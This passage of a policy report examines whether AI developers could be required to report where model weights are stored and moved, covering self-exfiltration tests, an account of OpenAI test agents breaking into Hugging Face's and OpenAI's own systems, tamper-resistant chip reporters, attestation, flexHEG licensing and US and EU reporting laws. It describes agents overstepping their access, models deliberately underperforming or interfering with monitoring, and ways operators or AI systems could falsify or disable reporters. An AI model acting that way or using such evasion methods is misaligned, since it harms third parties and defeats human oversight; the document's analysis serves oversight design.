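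Checking on arrival would reveal much less about a file than about a vial sent by parcel. If the parcel is late, somebody else may have the vial, whereas a file is usually late because a connection dropped. A thief can copy the file along the way without delaying it. Confirmation that the file reached Oslo also doesn't show whether Dublin has deleted the original.

Pathogens are a closer parallel to model weights than uranium is, because a laboratory that ships bacteria can keep some and the recipient can grow more. The programme therefore relies heavily on controlling who may hold the agents. At the end of 2024 it had approved 8,902 people for access, after an FBI check on each. An overseer of AI systems could license hosts and staff in a similar way, but it would have no such control over desktop computers that can run a compressed model.

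The programme's losses also suggest that an AI overseer should expect most unexplained gaps to be bookkeeping errors. Laboratories reported nine losses in 2024 and no thefts. One laboratory found the missing material after the programme had told the FBI. The other eight cases were record-keeping errors, such as when someone used or destroyed a sample without updating the inventory. An AI overseer would need a way to follow up gaps that didn't begin with a shutdown.

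### Copies that move themselves

These rules assume that a person decides to move the system and can report the move. There is no such person in self-exfiltration, in which an AI system copies its own weights to hardware outside its operator's control. The controller trigger would apply as soon as the copy arrived, but the overseer would receive a notice only if someone detected the copy.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures whether models have the skills for this. Its test set, RepliBench (2025), contains 20 evaluations, which cover obtaining model weights and computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks results on 11 of them. The best model of early 2023 succeeded in less than 5 per cent of attempts, and by the summer of 2025 two models had succeeded in more than 60 per cent.

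The strongest models did best at the early stages, such as buying computing power from a cloud company or passing the identity checks that financial services require. They struggled to install a copy and to keep their access to the machine. The Institute considered the models unlikely to succeed under real conditions and had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate without being told to.

The tests are simplified and cover each stage separately, while a real attempt would have to pass every stage in order without anyone noticing. A model with an independent 60 per cent chance of passing each of four stages would complete the whole sequence about 13 per cent of the time. That figure is only an illustration, since the models were weaker at the later stages. A model that could retry unnoticed would do better, and one that set off an alarm at its first mistake would do worse.

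RepliBench also tests only whether a model can copy itself, and a model with that ability may never try to use it. A model may also hide the ability by failing on purpose. The Institute found that some models can deliberately underperform when told to. It searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for signs that models did so unprompted and found none, though it acknowledges that its monitors might have missed some cases.

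The most important omission for a reporting rule is how long a copy would run before anyone found it. An overseer can't tell from a success rate whether the first notice would come after an hour or a month. The trend also covers only models released up to October 2025, and incidents the following summer suggest that some of the weaknesses had shrunk by then.

### What moved in the OpenAI incidents

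In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the computers of Hugging Face, whose site hosts Mistral's weights. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to Internal Model 1 (IM1), a research model for internal use only. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents went looking for the test's answers on other companies' systems.

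According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers between 11 and 13 July and gained administrator control of a group of connected machines. In the Institute's RepliBench tests a year earlier, models had struggled to get onto outside hardware and stay there. The comparison isn't exact, because the OpenAI agents used an enormous amount of computing and shared discoveries with one another, whereas RepliBench tests one model at a time on set tasks.

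OpenAI says the agents got passwords and keys, a limited amount of internal data, and four private code repositories from Hugging Face. None of that was a copy of an OpenAI model. The models could do all of this without leaving OpenAI, by sending commands over the internet from the test environment. A second copy of a model would have been little help in finding test answers, and servers that process datasets don't usually have the GPUs a large model needs.

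The evidence therefore suggests that agents acted on outside systems while their weights stayed where OpenAI had put them. It less strongly supports the claim that no weights left OpenAI's systems. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters and reached passwords for its cloud services, and OpenAI later quarantined IM1's weights. To be sure, an outsider would need a log of every read of the weights file from May to July.

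If a rule covers only moves of the weights, or of a copy able to run, none of the four triggers would have required a migration notice for the break-in at Hugging Face as OpenAI describes it, even though it was one of the most serious AI incidents so far.

A wider rule could also count notes, passwords and programs that the agents left on other machines. These are parts of the agent state, although they can't run the model by themselves. Under this rule, the triggers would have applied as follows.

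| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Triggers that apply under the wider rule |
|---|---|---|
| From 12 May | Left notes for one another on a server inside OpenAI | New machine |
| 26 May | Set up a small web application on Hugging Face | New machine, site and controller |
| 9 July | Took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform | New machine, site and controller |
| 11–13 July | Ran code on Hugging Face's servers | New machine, site and controller |
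| 19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | New machine |

The country trigger would have depended on where Hugging Face's and Modal's servers were, which made no difference to the harm.

The 26 May entry is the most interesting because it comes more than six weeks before the main break-in. OpenAI has no evidence that the two are connected, but a notice that a model under test had put a program on another company's computers might have led someone to examine the test environment more closely.

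The wider rule would be hard to comply with, however, because agents leave files on other companies' machines as part of their normal work. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions another OpenAI model, which escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A programmer's agent that posts to GitHub with permission would trigger the same notification. The rule would have to cover only hardware that the agent had no permission to use, which would make it more a duty to report security incidents than migrations.

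These events are usually called "containment failures", but the term covers both an agent that breaks into another company's database and one that copies its weights there, so it doesn't show whether anything migrated. LawAI (2026), an institute for research on law and AI, noted in August that Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute had also announced serious containment failures within a few weeks. An overseer who had only the label would have to ask each organization which of the two had happened, because switching off the operator's machines stops an agent that only broke into a database but may not stop one that copied its weights.

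### When the clock starts

The deadline for reporting an unauthorised move has to run from its discovery. Nobody at OpenAI had planned the agents' move into Hugging Face's systems, so nobody there could have given notice or asked for approval beforehand. A deadline counted from the move itself would also have failed, because the agents first ran code on those systems on 11 July and OpenAI didn't connect its own tests with the break-in until 20 July.

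It is hard to say when OpenAI discovered the problem. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which the staff on call traced to the test, but they advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of an internal server. They cleaned it up, and the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI says the leaders handling that response didn't understand the message board's significance.

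OpenAI's notice was due in late May if the clock starts when any employee sees the behaviour, but almost eight weeks later, on about 20 July, if it starts when a manager understands it. Using the later date rewards a company for not passing warnings up, while using the earlier one would require reports about many oddities that turn out to be harmless. A reasonable compromise might be to start the clock when a person or a monitoring tool first records the system acting on hardware that its operator doesn't control, whether or not anyone understands why.

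The pathogen rules suggest that notices could also come from the receiving side. A laboratory that receives a select agent it never ordered should secure it and tell the programme within 24 hours. An organisation whose computers an AI system breaks into could have a similar duty. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alarm and four days before OpenAI told Hugging Face where the attack came from. If Hugging Face had also reported to an overseer, the overseer could have asked every large AI developer to check its recent tests, and OpenAI might have found the agents before they reached its research cluster.

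This wouldn't work as well for a model that had quietly copied itself elsewhere. Hugging Face could see that it was being attacked, but a cloud company would see nothing unusual about a new customer that passes the identity checks, pays its bills and rents eight GPUs. Passing those checks, paying and renting computers are among the tasks that the Institute's models already did best. The copy would have a new machine, site and controller, but the cloud company would have no reason to report the move, and no other company would be able to.

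## Whether reporting can be built in so that it cannot be switched off

Every trigger in the previous section depends on someone filing a notice, and an operator with something to hide has little reason to file one. Several proposals would therefore have the machine report automatically. A reporting mechanism is override-resistant if neither the operator nor the AI system can stop or falsify its reports without an overseer noticing or the system becoming unable to run. The difficulty of building one depends largely on where in the machine it is located.

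### Four places to put the reporter

A developer could train the model itself to send a message whenever it moves to new hardware. However, the model has no information about where it is running unless someone includes the location in its input text or gives it a tool to look it up. If the operator's standing instructions give the location as Dublin, even an honest model running in Oslo will report Dublin. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model to stop reporting. The model might even stop without being told to, since some models have interfered with monitoring in tests.

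The program that runs the model is a better place for the reporting code. Serving software such as vLLM could look up the machine's network address, get its data centre from the cloud service, calculate the fingerprint of the weights file and send all this to the overseer every hour. But the operator's engineers can edit the program, and they could delete the few lines that send the report without breaking anything else. They could also make a machine in Oslo send the details of one in Dublin.

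The model and ordinary programs can't tamper with reporting software in the host's operating system unless one of them gains administrator rights, as OpenAI's agents did on a research cluster in July 2026. The operator's administrators already have those rights. On rented hardware, the cloud company usually runs another layer of software beneath the customer's operating system. That layer can simulate a machine, and the reporting software would then describe the simulated hardware instead of the real hardware.

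The lowest level at which reporting can be built in is the chip and its firmware, the basic code that runs on the chip itself. Many chips have secure boot, which means they start only firmware that the manufacturer has signed with a secret key. An operator without that key can't normally install altered reporting code. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the most common way around this. The attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the chip's voltage just as the chip checks the signature. A chip without protection against this can accept the altered firmware.

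| Where the reporter sits | Who can alter it | What a false report looks like | What a missing report looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's trained behaviour | Anyone who can retrain or instruct the model, and perhaps the model itself | A sincere message with the wrong city | A model with nothing to report |
| The program around the model | The operator's engineers | A normal message with another machine's details | A crash or a software update |
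| The operating system | The operator's administrators or the cloud company | A normal message about simulated hardware | A machine under repair |
| The chip and its firmware | The manufacturer or a well-equipped laboratory | A correctly signed message made with a stolen key | A chip with no power or no connection |

The embedded audit software that received few top scores from the Delphi panel could be installed in any of the first three places. Fewer people can alter a reporter in the chip than one in the serving program, but reports can go missing for innocent reasons wherever the reporter is installed.

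### What ship transponders show about missing reports

Ships have carried self-reporting devices for years, and researchers have measured how often crews switch them off. The automatic identification system (AIS) is a radio transponder that broadcasts a ship's identity and position so that other ships can avoid it. Satellites also pick up the signals, so AIS can be used to monitor fishing fleets, but a crew can switch off the transponder and keep fishing.

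In *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (*Science Advances*, 2022), Welch, Clavelle and colleagues looked for crews that had switched off their transponders on purpose. They searched for gaps in more than 3.7 billion messages from fishing vessels between 2017 and 2019. Most of the work was distinguishing switched-off transponders from lost signals. In *Detecting suspicious activities at sea based on anomalies in Automatic Identification Systems* (2018), Ford, Peel and colleagues name two innocent causes of gaps: too many ships transmitting in one area, and poor equipment on the ship or at the receiver.

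To exclude these, Welch and colleagues kept only gaps that lasted at least 12 hours and were more than 50 nautical miles from shore, in areas where satellites normally receive more than ten positions a day from each vessel. They also set a threshold of 14 positions in the 12 hours before the gap, to count only vessels whose signals had been arriving regularly.

The study found 55,368 suspected cases. More than 40 per cent of the fishing vessels in these waters had at least one, and the gaps hid up to 6 per cent of the fleet's activity, or over 4.9 million hours. With gaps capped at two weeks, the share was 3.2 per cent. Among tuna purse seiners, which catch whole schools in a large net, it was as high as 21 per cent.

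When the researchers tested their method on gaps with known causes, 86 per cent of those it flagged were deliberate. About one in seven was therefore flagged wrongly, even after they had excluded the doubtful gaps. With those included, a gap is much weaker evidence that a crew switched off its transponder. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* attributes most of the hidden activity there to technical problems such as poor satellite coverage, and only 11 to 16 per cent to crews switching off their transponders.

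An AI overseer should do better than this, because a data centre stays in one place and has a wired connection. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip could frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that someone should investigate any chip that misses one. But if 300 machines reported every hour, and one in a thousand of their 7,200 daily reports went missing, the overseer would have about seven missing reports a day to investigate from a single operator. The reporter would also need to send a closing message at each planned shutdown, or the machines that a service switches off every night would all look suspicious.

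Crews also had lawful reasons to switch off AIS. Some seem to have been hiding from pirates, and others from competitors who would follow them to good fishing grounds. American trawlers off Alaska switched off AIS, but US authorities could still track them through a separate government system that crews may not legally disable and whose signals competitors cannot receive. AI operators have a similar reason for secrecy, because thieves might use a list of backups. If only the overseer can read the reports, operators lose their best excuse for switching off reporting.

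A second device sometimes showed where a ship was after its crew had turned off the main transponder. One crew left a transponder broadcasting on its fishing gear, which revealed a meeting with a refrigerated cargo ship, though both ships had permission to transfer fish there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar check for data centres, where an overseer could compare the operator's reports with data from power meters and devices that record network traffic. For example, a machine that stops reporting but keeps drawing full power probably hasn't crashed.

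None of these methods finds a vessel that never had a transponder, because it never sent a signal that could show a gap. Vessels with AIS account for an estimated 50 to 80 per cent of fishing more than 100 nautical miles from shore. A copy of a model that someone starts on a machine without a reporter would be just as hard to find as a vessel without AIS.

### The objection that software can always be removed

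The main objection to a built-in reporter takes three lines.

1. Whoever controls a machine can change the software on it.
2. The reporter is software.
3. So whoever controls the machine can remove the reporter.

The conclusion follows, and both premises seem true for a reporter in the model, the serving program or the operating system. Secure boot casts doubt on the first premise. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's 2025 *Keep the Future Human*, points out that most modern phones install only approved operating systems, and that a thief can't use a phone that its owner has locked. The person holding such a phone controls it in one sense, but the manufacturer has the key for approving what it runs. The premise is still true of anyone who can defeat the chip's protection, so the strength of the objection depends on the attacker's skill and money.

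Defenders of built-in reporting can also accept that an operator can remove the reporter, and try to make removal pointless. Attestation keeps the operator from hiding the removal, and a permission that expires makes the model stop working afterwards.

### How attestation works

An attestation is a signed statement from a chip about which software it is running. The chip signs with a built-in secret key, like the one used in a location check, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key that the manufacturer publishes.

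1. A small program that nobody can change calculates the fingerprint of the firmware before starting it.
2. The firmware calculates the fingerprint of the operating system, and the operating system those of the reporter and the serving software.
3. The chip adds each fingerprint to a running record.
4. The verifier, which could be the overseer's server, sends the chip a fresh random number.
5. The chip signs the record and the random number together with its secret key.
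6. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, then compares the record with a list of approved software.

The running record prevents a later layer from covering up an earlier one. Software can't set the record to a value of its choice. It can only add to it:

$$r_i = H(r_{i-1} \,\|\, h_i)$$

Here *h<sub>i</sub>* is the fingerprint of layer *i*, *r<sub>i</sub>* is the record after that layer, *H* is the method that calculates fingerprints, and the double bar joins two numbers end to end. If an engineer changes one character of the reporter, its fingerprint changes, and so does the final record. No practical method can find another program that produces the approved record.

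As in a location check, the random number has to be new each time. Otherwise an operator could remove the reporter and keep sending an old answer.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already uses a similar check to confirm that a chip is genuine and its firmware unaltered. Petrie and Aarne describe how two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, go further by signing a record of the code and data used to train a model. If the chip also included the fingerprint of the weights in its record, an overseer could learn which model the chip was running. Adding a delay-based location check would confirm that the chip running that model was somewhere near Oslo.

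The record describes the software as it was when it started. If an intruder later takes over the running reporter through a programming error, the fingerprints stay the same and the chip still signs the approved record. The approved list also needs constant updating, because every security update to the operating system produces a new fingerprint. A machine that installs an update before the overseer has added the new fingerprint to the list will look tampered with.

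An attestation covers only the chip that signs it. Suppose an operator runs a model on 64 chips in Oslo, and each chip proves every hour that it is running the approved reporter. The operator has also loaded the same weights onto eight ordinary GPUs in Dublin, without the reporter. The attestations from Oslo are all genuine, but they don't reveal the copy in Dublin. Petrie and Aarne say that such methods make a record harder to falsify but don't prevent a developer from using different software.

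Baker and colleagues would narrow this gap by having each chip sign a certificate for every job it runs, with secure boot preventing the operator from skipping any. An overseer could then compare the total certified work with what the chips could have done in that time. This method, called compute accounting, can show that known chips have not been doing undeclared work. However, Baker and colleagues designed their methods to find jobs that occupy thousands of chips for months, and one running copy of a finished model is far smaller. In the invented service with 300 eight-GPU machines, an undeclared copy on four GPUs would use about 0.17 per cent of the capacity, so the accounting would have to be very precise to reveal it. Compute accounting would never reveal a backup on a disk, because keeping a stored file requires no computing.

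### Weights that run only while reports arrive

Run-only-while-reporting designs try to make an AI system stop working if it stops reporting, unlike a ship, which still works after its crew switches off the transponder. These designs encrypt the weights and give the chips permission to use them for a limited time. The machine has to report to renew that permission.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), written for the British research funding agency ARIA, describes the most developed plan of this kind, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Each AI chip sits in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and everything outside the enclosure. If someone breaks into the enclosure, sensors trigger the erasure of the secret keys inside and can also trigger the destruction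 of the AI chip, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses.

The guarantee processor could encrypt weights before they leave the device, so that only particular other flexHEG devices can decrypt them, and log every transfer. The devices could then prove that a model's weights had gone only to a certain set of machines. For a model trained entirely inside such devices, the log would list every machine that could run it, which no audit of fingerprints on disks can do. The overseer would hardly need to know where the encrypted backups were, because a copy on a stolen disk would be useless without one of the listed devices.

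Migration notices could come from the same mechanism. In one version that Petrie and Aarne describe, a guarantee processor has to contact an outside authority before it sends data to another device, and the reply contains the public key it needs to encrypt the data. The authority would learn of a move from Dublin to Oslo beforehand because the Dublin machine couldn't encrypt the weights for Oslo without that key.

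This plan makes it harder to restore a system. If a fire destroys all the listed devices, nobody can use the encrypted backup in Toronto, even if it is intact. The operator would have to register spare devices in advance or leave a recovery key with someone, and anyone who stole that key could decrypt the backup.

Petrie and colleagues also discuss operating licences, which a chip needs to keep working and which expire. They consider expiry the only reliable remote off-switch, because a chip's owner controls which messages reach it and could block a "stop" signal. Blocking messages would not give the owner a new licence when the old one expired.

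Aguirre proposes the same principle and calls it metered training or inference (inference means running a finished model). A "governor" licenses a certain amount of use, and the user has to ask again when it runs out. Several governors could share control, with, say, any three of five having to sign. The governor can measure the amount in hours, calculations or perhaps tokens. Counting calculations has an advantage when the chip is in somebody else's building, because it doesn't depend on a clock that the owner might turn back.

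The *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human propose that a cluster able to perform 10<sup>18</sup> calculations a second would need regular permission from a remote governor, who would also receive data on how the owner was using it. Aguirre equates that threshold to roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The compressed Mistral Large 4 runs on four data-centre GPUs, so an operator could start well over a hundred copies, each on its own small cluster, without permission for any of them. The threshold suits Aguirre's purpose of preventing superintelligence, but a reporting duty that used it would miss most copies of today's models.

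An overseer could refuse a permission, so Baker and colleagues also describe a milder arrangement in which a few of the operator's own chips grant the permissions and the overseer monitors all communication with those chips. The overseer would learn of every renewal but couldn't veto one, which is close to what a reporting duty requires.

The original idea for flexHEGs, from the researcher David Dalrymple, was almost the opposite of a reporting duty. The chips would enforce agreed rules by themselves, without the authorities knowing where they were or what they were doing. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could do this. They expect inspections to be necessary, which would require a register of the devices' owners and locations.

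### A 24-hour permission and a 28-minute copy

Suppose the 16-bit version of Mistral Large 4 were a closed model, and its operator could run it only on approved chips in Dublin with a permission that lasts 24 hours. At noon on Monday the chips report and receive a new permission. A minute later the operator blocks all further reports.

The model can run in Dublin until noon on Tuesday. In that time the operator could send about 51 complete copies over a 10-gigabit line, at 28 minutes each. If the copies are encrypted, none of them will run on unapproved chips, and the Dublin copy will also stop running at noon on Tuesday. The speed of copying therefore hardly matters here, although it quickly makes a list of locations out of date.

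If the copies are not encrypted, a single transfer is enough for the system to keep running after the Dublin chips stop on Tuesday. By 12.29 on Monday, a complete copy is on a machine that has never needed permission to run.

A shorter permission wouldn't prevent this. Even if it lasted only 20 minutes, the operator could keep reporting from Dublin while the unencrypted copy left. Every report would be accurate, and the chips would receive every renewal.

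Shorter permissions do limit how long a system runs after an overseer refuses to renew, but they make the service more fragile. Let *L* be the length of a permission and *r* the time between renewals, with each renewal starting a new full period. The longest failure of the overseer's server that the service is sure to survive is

$$T_{\text{outage}} = L - r$$

After a refusal, the system keeps running for between *L* − *r* and *L*. With a 24-hour permission and hourly renewals, the hospitals' delivery agent could keep working through a 23-hour server failure, but a dangerous agent would also have at least 23 hours left. With a 20-minute permission and renewals every five minutes, the dangerous agent would stop within 20 minutes, but a 16-minute fault at the overseer's office could stop the hospitals' deliveries. The overseer can't reduce the time a dangerous agent has left without increasing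 the risk that a fault stops a useful one. It could also send an immediate stop signal, but this would work only if the operator let it through.

### Why one unencrypted copy is enough

An unencrypted copy could come from several places. The operator may have made backups before the scheme began, and the forgotten drive in Dublin would still work as it did in April. The operator may have trained the model on chips without a guarantee processor. If the developer has published the weights, unencrypted copies are already public. Even in a well-run system, a chip has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, so anyone who can get inside the enclosure and keep the chip working can read them.

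The last of these shows why a reporting duty needs better hardware than most of the uses the hardware's designers have in mind. A developer would have to tamper with a large share of its chips to break a limit on training unnoticed. Petrie and Aarne think that even older kinds of seals, which attackers can apparently defeat one at a time, would make this difficult. But an attacker who wants to extract a model needs to break into only one machine that holds a full copy. In the service with 300 machines, that is a third of one per cent of the hardware, and the other 299 enclosures no longer protect the model once it has been extracted.

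The copy still needs somewhere to run, but Petrie and colleagues expect that determined actors will always find some computing power outside the scheme. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss registering existing AI chips that lack the mechanism, but think consumer graphics cards could probably be exempt. With that exemption, registration would not cover the desktop computers that can run a compressed model.

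The scheme seems much more useful against the AI system itself. Even if a system trying to copy its weights elsewhere took over the serving program and the operating system, the guarantee processor would still encrypt whatever left the enclosure. To get an unencrypted copy, the system would need a flaw in the guarantee processor's code, a stolen recovery key or a person willing to open the enclosure.

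### Provable contracts

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to eliminate flaws in code. They propose provable contracts, in which secure hardware allows an action only after checking that it complies with a precise mathematical specification. Programs would carry a proof that they meet the specification, and the hardware would run them only after checking that proof, which is much easier than finding one. In their view, people would comply because violation was physically impossible rather than because they feared a court.

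Reporting is a promising use for this approach because the rule is simple. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that a requirement such as not driving humanity extinct is hard to specify. By contrast, "decrypt the weights only with a valid receipt for a report less than 24 hours old" is nearly a specification already. Tegmark and Omohundro also doubt that anyone could prove much about a neural network, because they consider its inner workings too messy, and they expect safe AI systems to take another form. A reporting rule avoids that difficulty because the proof would have to cover only the reporter and the code that releases the key. Engineers have already written a small operating system, seL4, and proved it correct, although Tegmark and Omohundro call the effort gargantuan. They expect AI to do such work much faster in future.

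Such a proof would protect against an intruder who takes over a running reporter through a programming error, an attack that attestation misses. It would not stop an attacker who disturbs the chip's voltage, because the proof applies to a mathematical description that the real chip no longer matches under the wrong voltage. Tegmark and Omohundro would include physical security in the specification, but Aarne and Petrie consider physical defences much less suitable for mathematical proof than software.

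A contract of this kind also cannot guarantee that no other copy exists, because a machine can check only its own state and the messages it receives, and neither shows whether there is a copy on a drive in somebody's desk. Tegmark and Omohundro propose a worldwide standard under which all sufficiently powerful hardware would not run unproven code. That would make a copy on the drive harmless, but only once the chips that companies have already bought are gone.

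### How secure the hardware is, and how long better versions would take

Aguirre writes that the relevant chips already contain the hardware needed for a first version of his scheme, though the *Appendixes* add that robust versions would require changes to later generations. But Baker and colleagues expect current chips to have flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture. They note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certificate. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for attestation and for protecting data during use. If chips have such flaws, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

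Dedicated enclosures have a better record. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest rating under the main American standard for such equipment, and no public report that anyone had broken them. They think states can probably still break them. Those devices protect small security chips, while an enclosure for an AI chip has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat, so it needs openings for air or pipes for liquid.

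Whether this is good enough depends on the opponent. Petrie and Aarne suggest that attestation on existing chips may be sufficient for regulation within one country, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. That seems right if the effort needs many engineers, who would all have to keep the secret. The argument is less reassuring about the extraction of a single model, which a handful of people might manage. Neither attestation on existing chips nor the best existing enclosure looks sufficient against a state with its own laboratories.

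Petrie and Aarne published their estimates of how long better versions would take in April 2025.

| Version | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Enclosure that shows signs of tampering, for existing data centres | 1 to 3 years |
| Full system by firmware update or added parts, if fitting it proves easy | 2 to 4 years |
| Mechanism built into new chips, until these displace the old ones at the frontier | 3.7 to 7.9 years |

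The last estimate is the sum of two others. A manufacturer might need one to four years to add the mechanism to its designs, and the previous generation of chips would then remain useful for developing the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If a manufacturer began at the start of 2027, both stages would be complete between about September 2030 and the end of 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, so they recommend starting with parts that others can add to existing machines, such as a modified network card.

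A device that only reports might be ready somewhat sooner than a full flexHEG. Petrie and Aarne divide the research into four projects, and the two hardest to specify deal with reconstructing what a group of chips has calculated and judging whether it followed the rules. Reporting needs little of that, because it only requires tracking which weights a machine has decrypted and where it has sent them. By their figures, the other two projects, the enclosure and the guarantee processor, would take 14 to 54 person-years in total. The computing overhead also looks modest, as they estimate that encrypting everything an H100 exchanges with its neighbours over its fastest links would take about 3 per cent of its computing power.

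For a reporting duty, the wait for old chips to disappear would be longer than the table suggests. The estimate ends when old chips are no longer useful for developing frontier models, but they can still run finished ones. An H100 too slow to train the leading model of 2031 could still help run an unencrypted copy of it, with no guarantee processor to report the copy.

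## How a reporting duty could be enforced

Governments already require AI developers to report some things, mostly accidents. None of the laws and bills described here would require an operator to tell the authorities where its backups are, or that it is moving a model from Dublin to Oslo. Several do cover stolen weights, and some cover weights that an AI system takes for itself. These laws and bills also show how large a penalty legislators have been willing to impose on AI companies, and a location duty would probably rely on similar penalties.

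### Reporting laws in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Companies that sign the 2025 Code of Practice have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the exfiltration of weights by a thief or by the model itself. They also agree to keep a secure internal register of the devices and locations where they store unreleased weights. The register is close to a manifest, but no overseer receives it. The Commission can demand information from developers, so it could presumably request the register after a breach.

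The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. But the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so SB 53 doesn't require a developer to report a theft that has hurt nobody.

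New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version published by the New York State Senate covered the theft, accidental release or "escape" of weights whenever the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the act in December 2025 and negotiated an amendment with legislators, who took it up in January. The amended definition on the Senate's website covers fewer thefts because it has the same injury condition as California's, and it no longer includes the word "escape". Developers have 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California.

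Two bills in the U.S. Congress take different approaches. The House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if a company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to shut the system down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order it to do so. The company would also have to report certain incidents within 15 days. These include a system gaining access to its own weights without permission, even if no one is hurt, but not a person stealing the weights.

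Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it was still in committee on 26 November. House Democrats had just elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, and he wanted the House to pass the bill before the current Congress ended in January.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require developers to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or exfiltration of them, to the Commerce Department, whether or not it caused injury. The developer would have 72 hours from when it learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had happened.

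| Law or bill | A thief copies the weights and nobody gets hurt | An AI copies out its own weights and nobody gets hurt | Deadline | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Report | Report | 5 days | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | No report | Report only if the AI deceived its developer to get round controls and this materially raised catastrophic risk | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
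| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | No report | As in California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | No report | Report, unless it happened in structured testing | 15 days | $2 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Report | Report | 72 hours | $1 million a day |

Requiring an injury before operators must report unauthorised access to weights makes little sense. By the time a stolen copy has caused one, it may have been circulating for months, and the overseer will have missed the chance to search while there were few copies. Without the injury condition, though, "unauthorised access" could include an engineer opening the wrong folder, so the FRONTIER Act might produce many trivial reports. A rule limited to weights that have left the operator's hardware would avoid most of them.

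The Kill Switch Act's exception for testing is harder to defend. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a structured test of an unreleased model, and Broadband Breakfast asks whether the bill would cover such an incident. It isn't clear whether an agent is still in a test once it is running code on another company's servers. The exception would work better if it covered only what an agent does on hardware that the tester controls.

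Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, but the draft on Lieu's website is date-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The bill was therefore written before its drafters had heard of the incident, which may be why its definitions fit the incident so badly.

### Telling silence from a clean record

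An enforcer has to notice when a report is missing. This is difficult with incident reports because most developers have nothing to report most of the time, so a regulator who hears nothing for three months can't tell whether nothing happened or the company concealed a theft. If a location report were due on the first of every month, a missing one would itself be a breach, and the regulator could act without knowing anything about the company's affairs.

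California already requires a regular report that could include this information. Under SB 53, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Adding the number of copies of each model and the countries they are in would take little extra work. The report would also cover systems that a company uses only in-house, which the Kill Switch Act leaves out.

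A false report is harder to notice than a missing one. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Under a similar rule for manifests, a company that left the portable drive in Dublin off its manifest would probably escape punishment if it had forgotten the drive, but not if it had hidden it. The state would usually need help from someone inside the company to prove which had happened.

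SB 53 gives some whistleblowers fairly strong protection. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But these protections cover only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, and a storage engineer who noticed an unlisted copy might not be one of them. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report breaches of the law, but leaving a copy off a list breaks the law only if a law requires the list.

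The two federal bills would add ways to catch lies. The Kill Switch Act would let officials demand documents and take testimony under oath. A manager who lies under oath is personally at risk, while the company gets most of the benefit, so an oath may deter people whom a corporate fine would not. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license private auditors, called independent verification organisations. They would have access to the largest developers' records, staff and systems, and report at least every six months. That access would let them check a manifest without any new powers, although they would still have trouble finding unlisted copies.

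### How much a fine can deter

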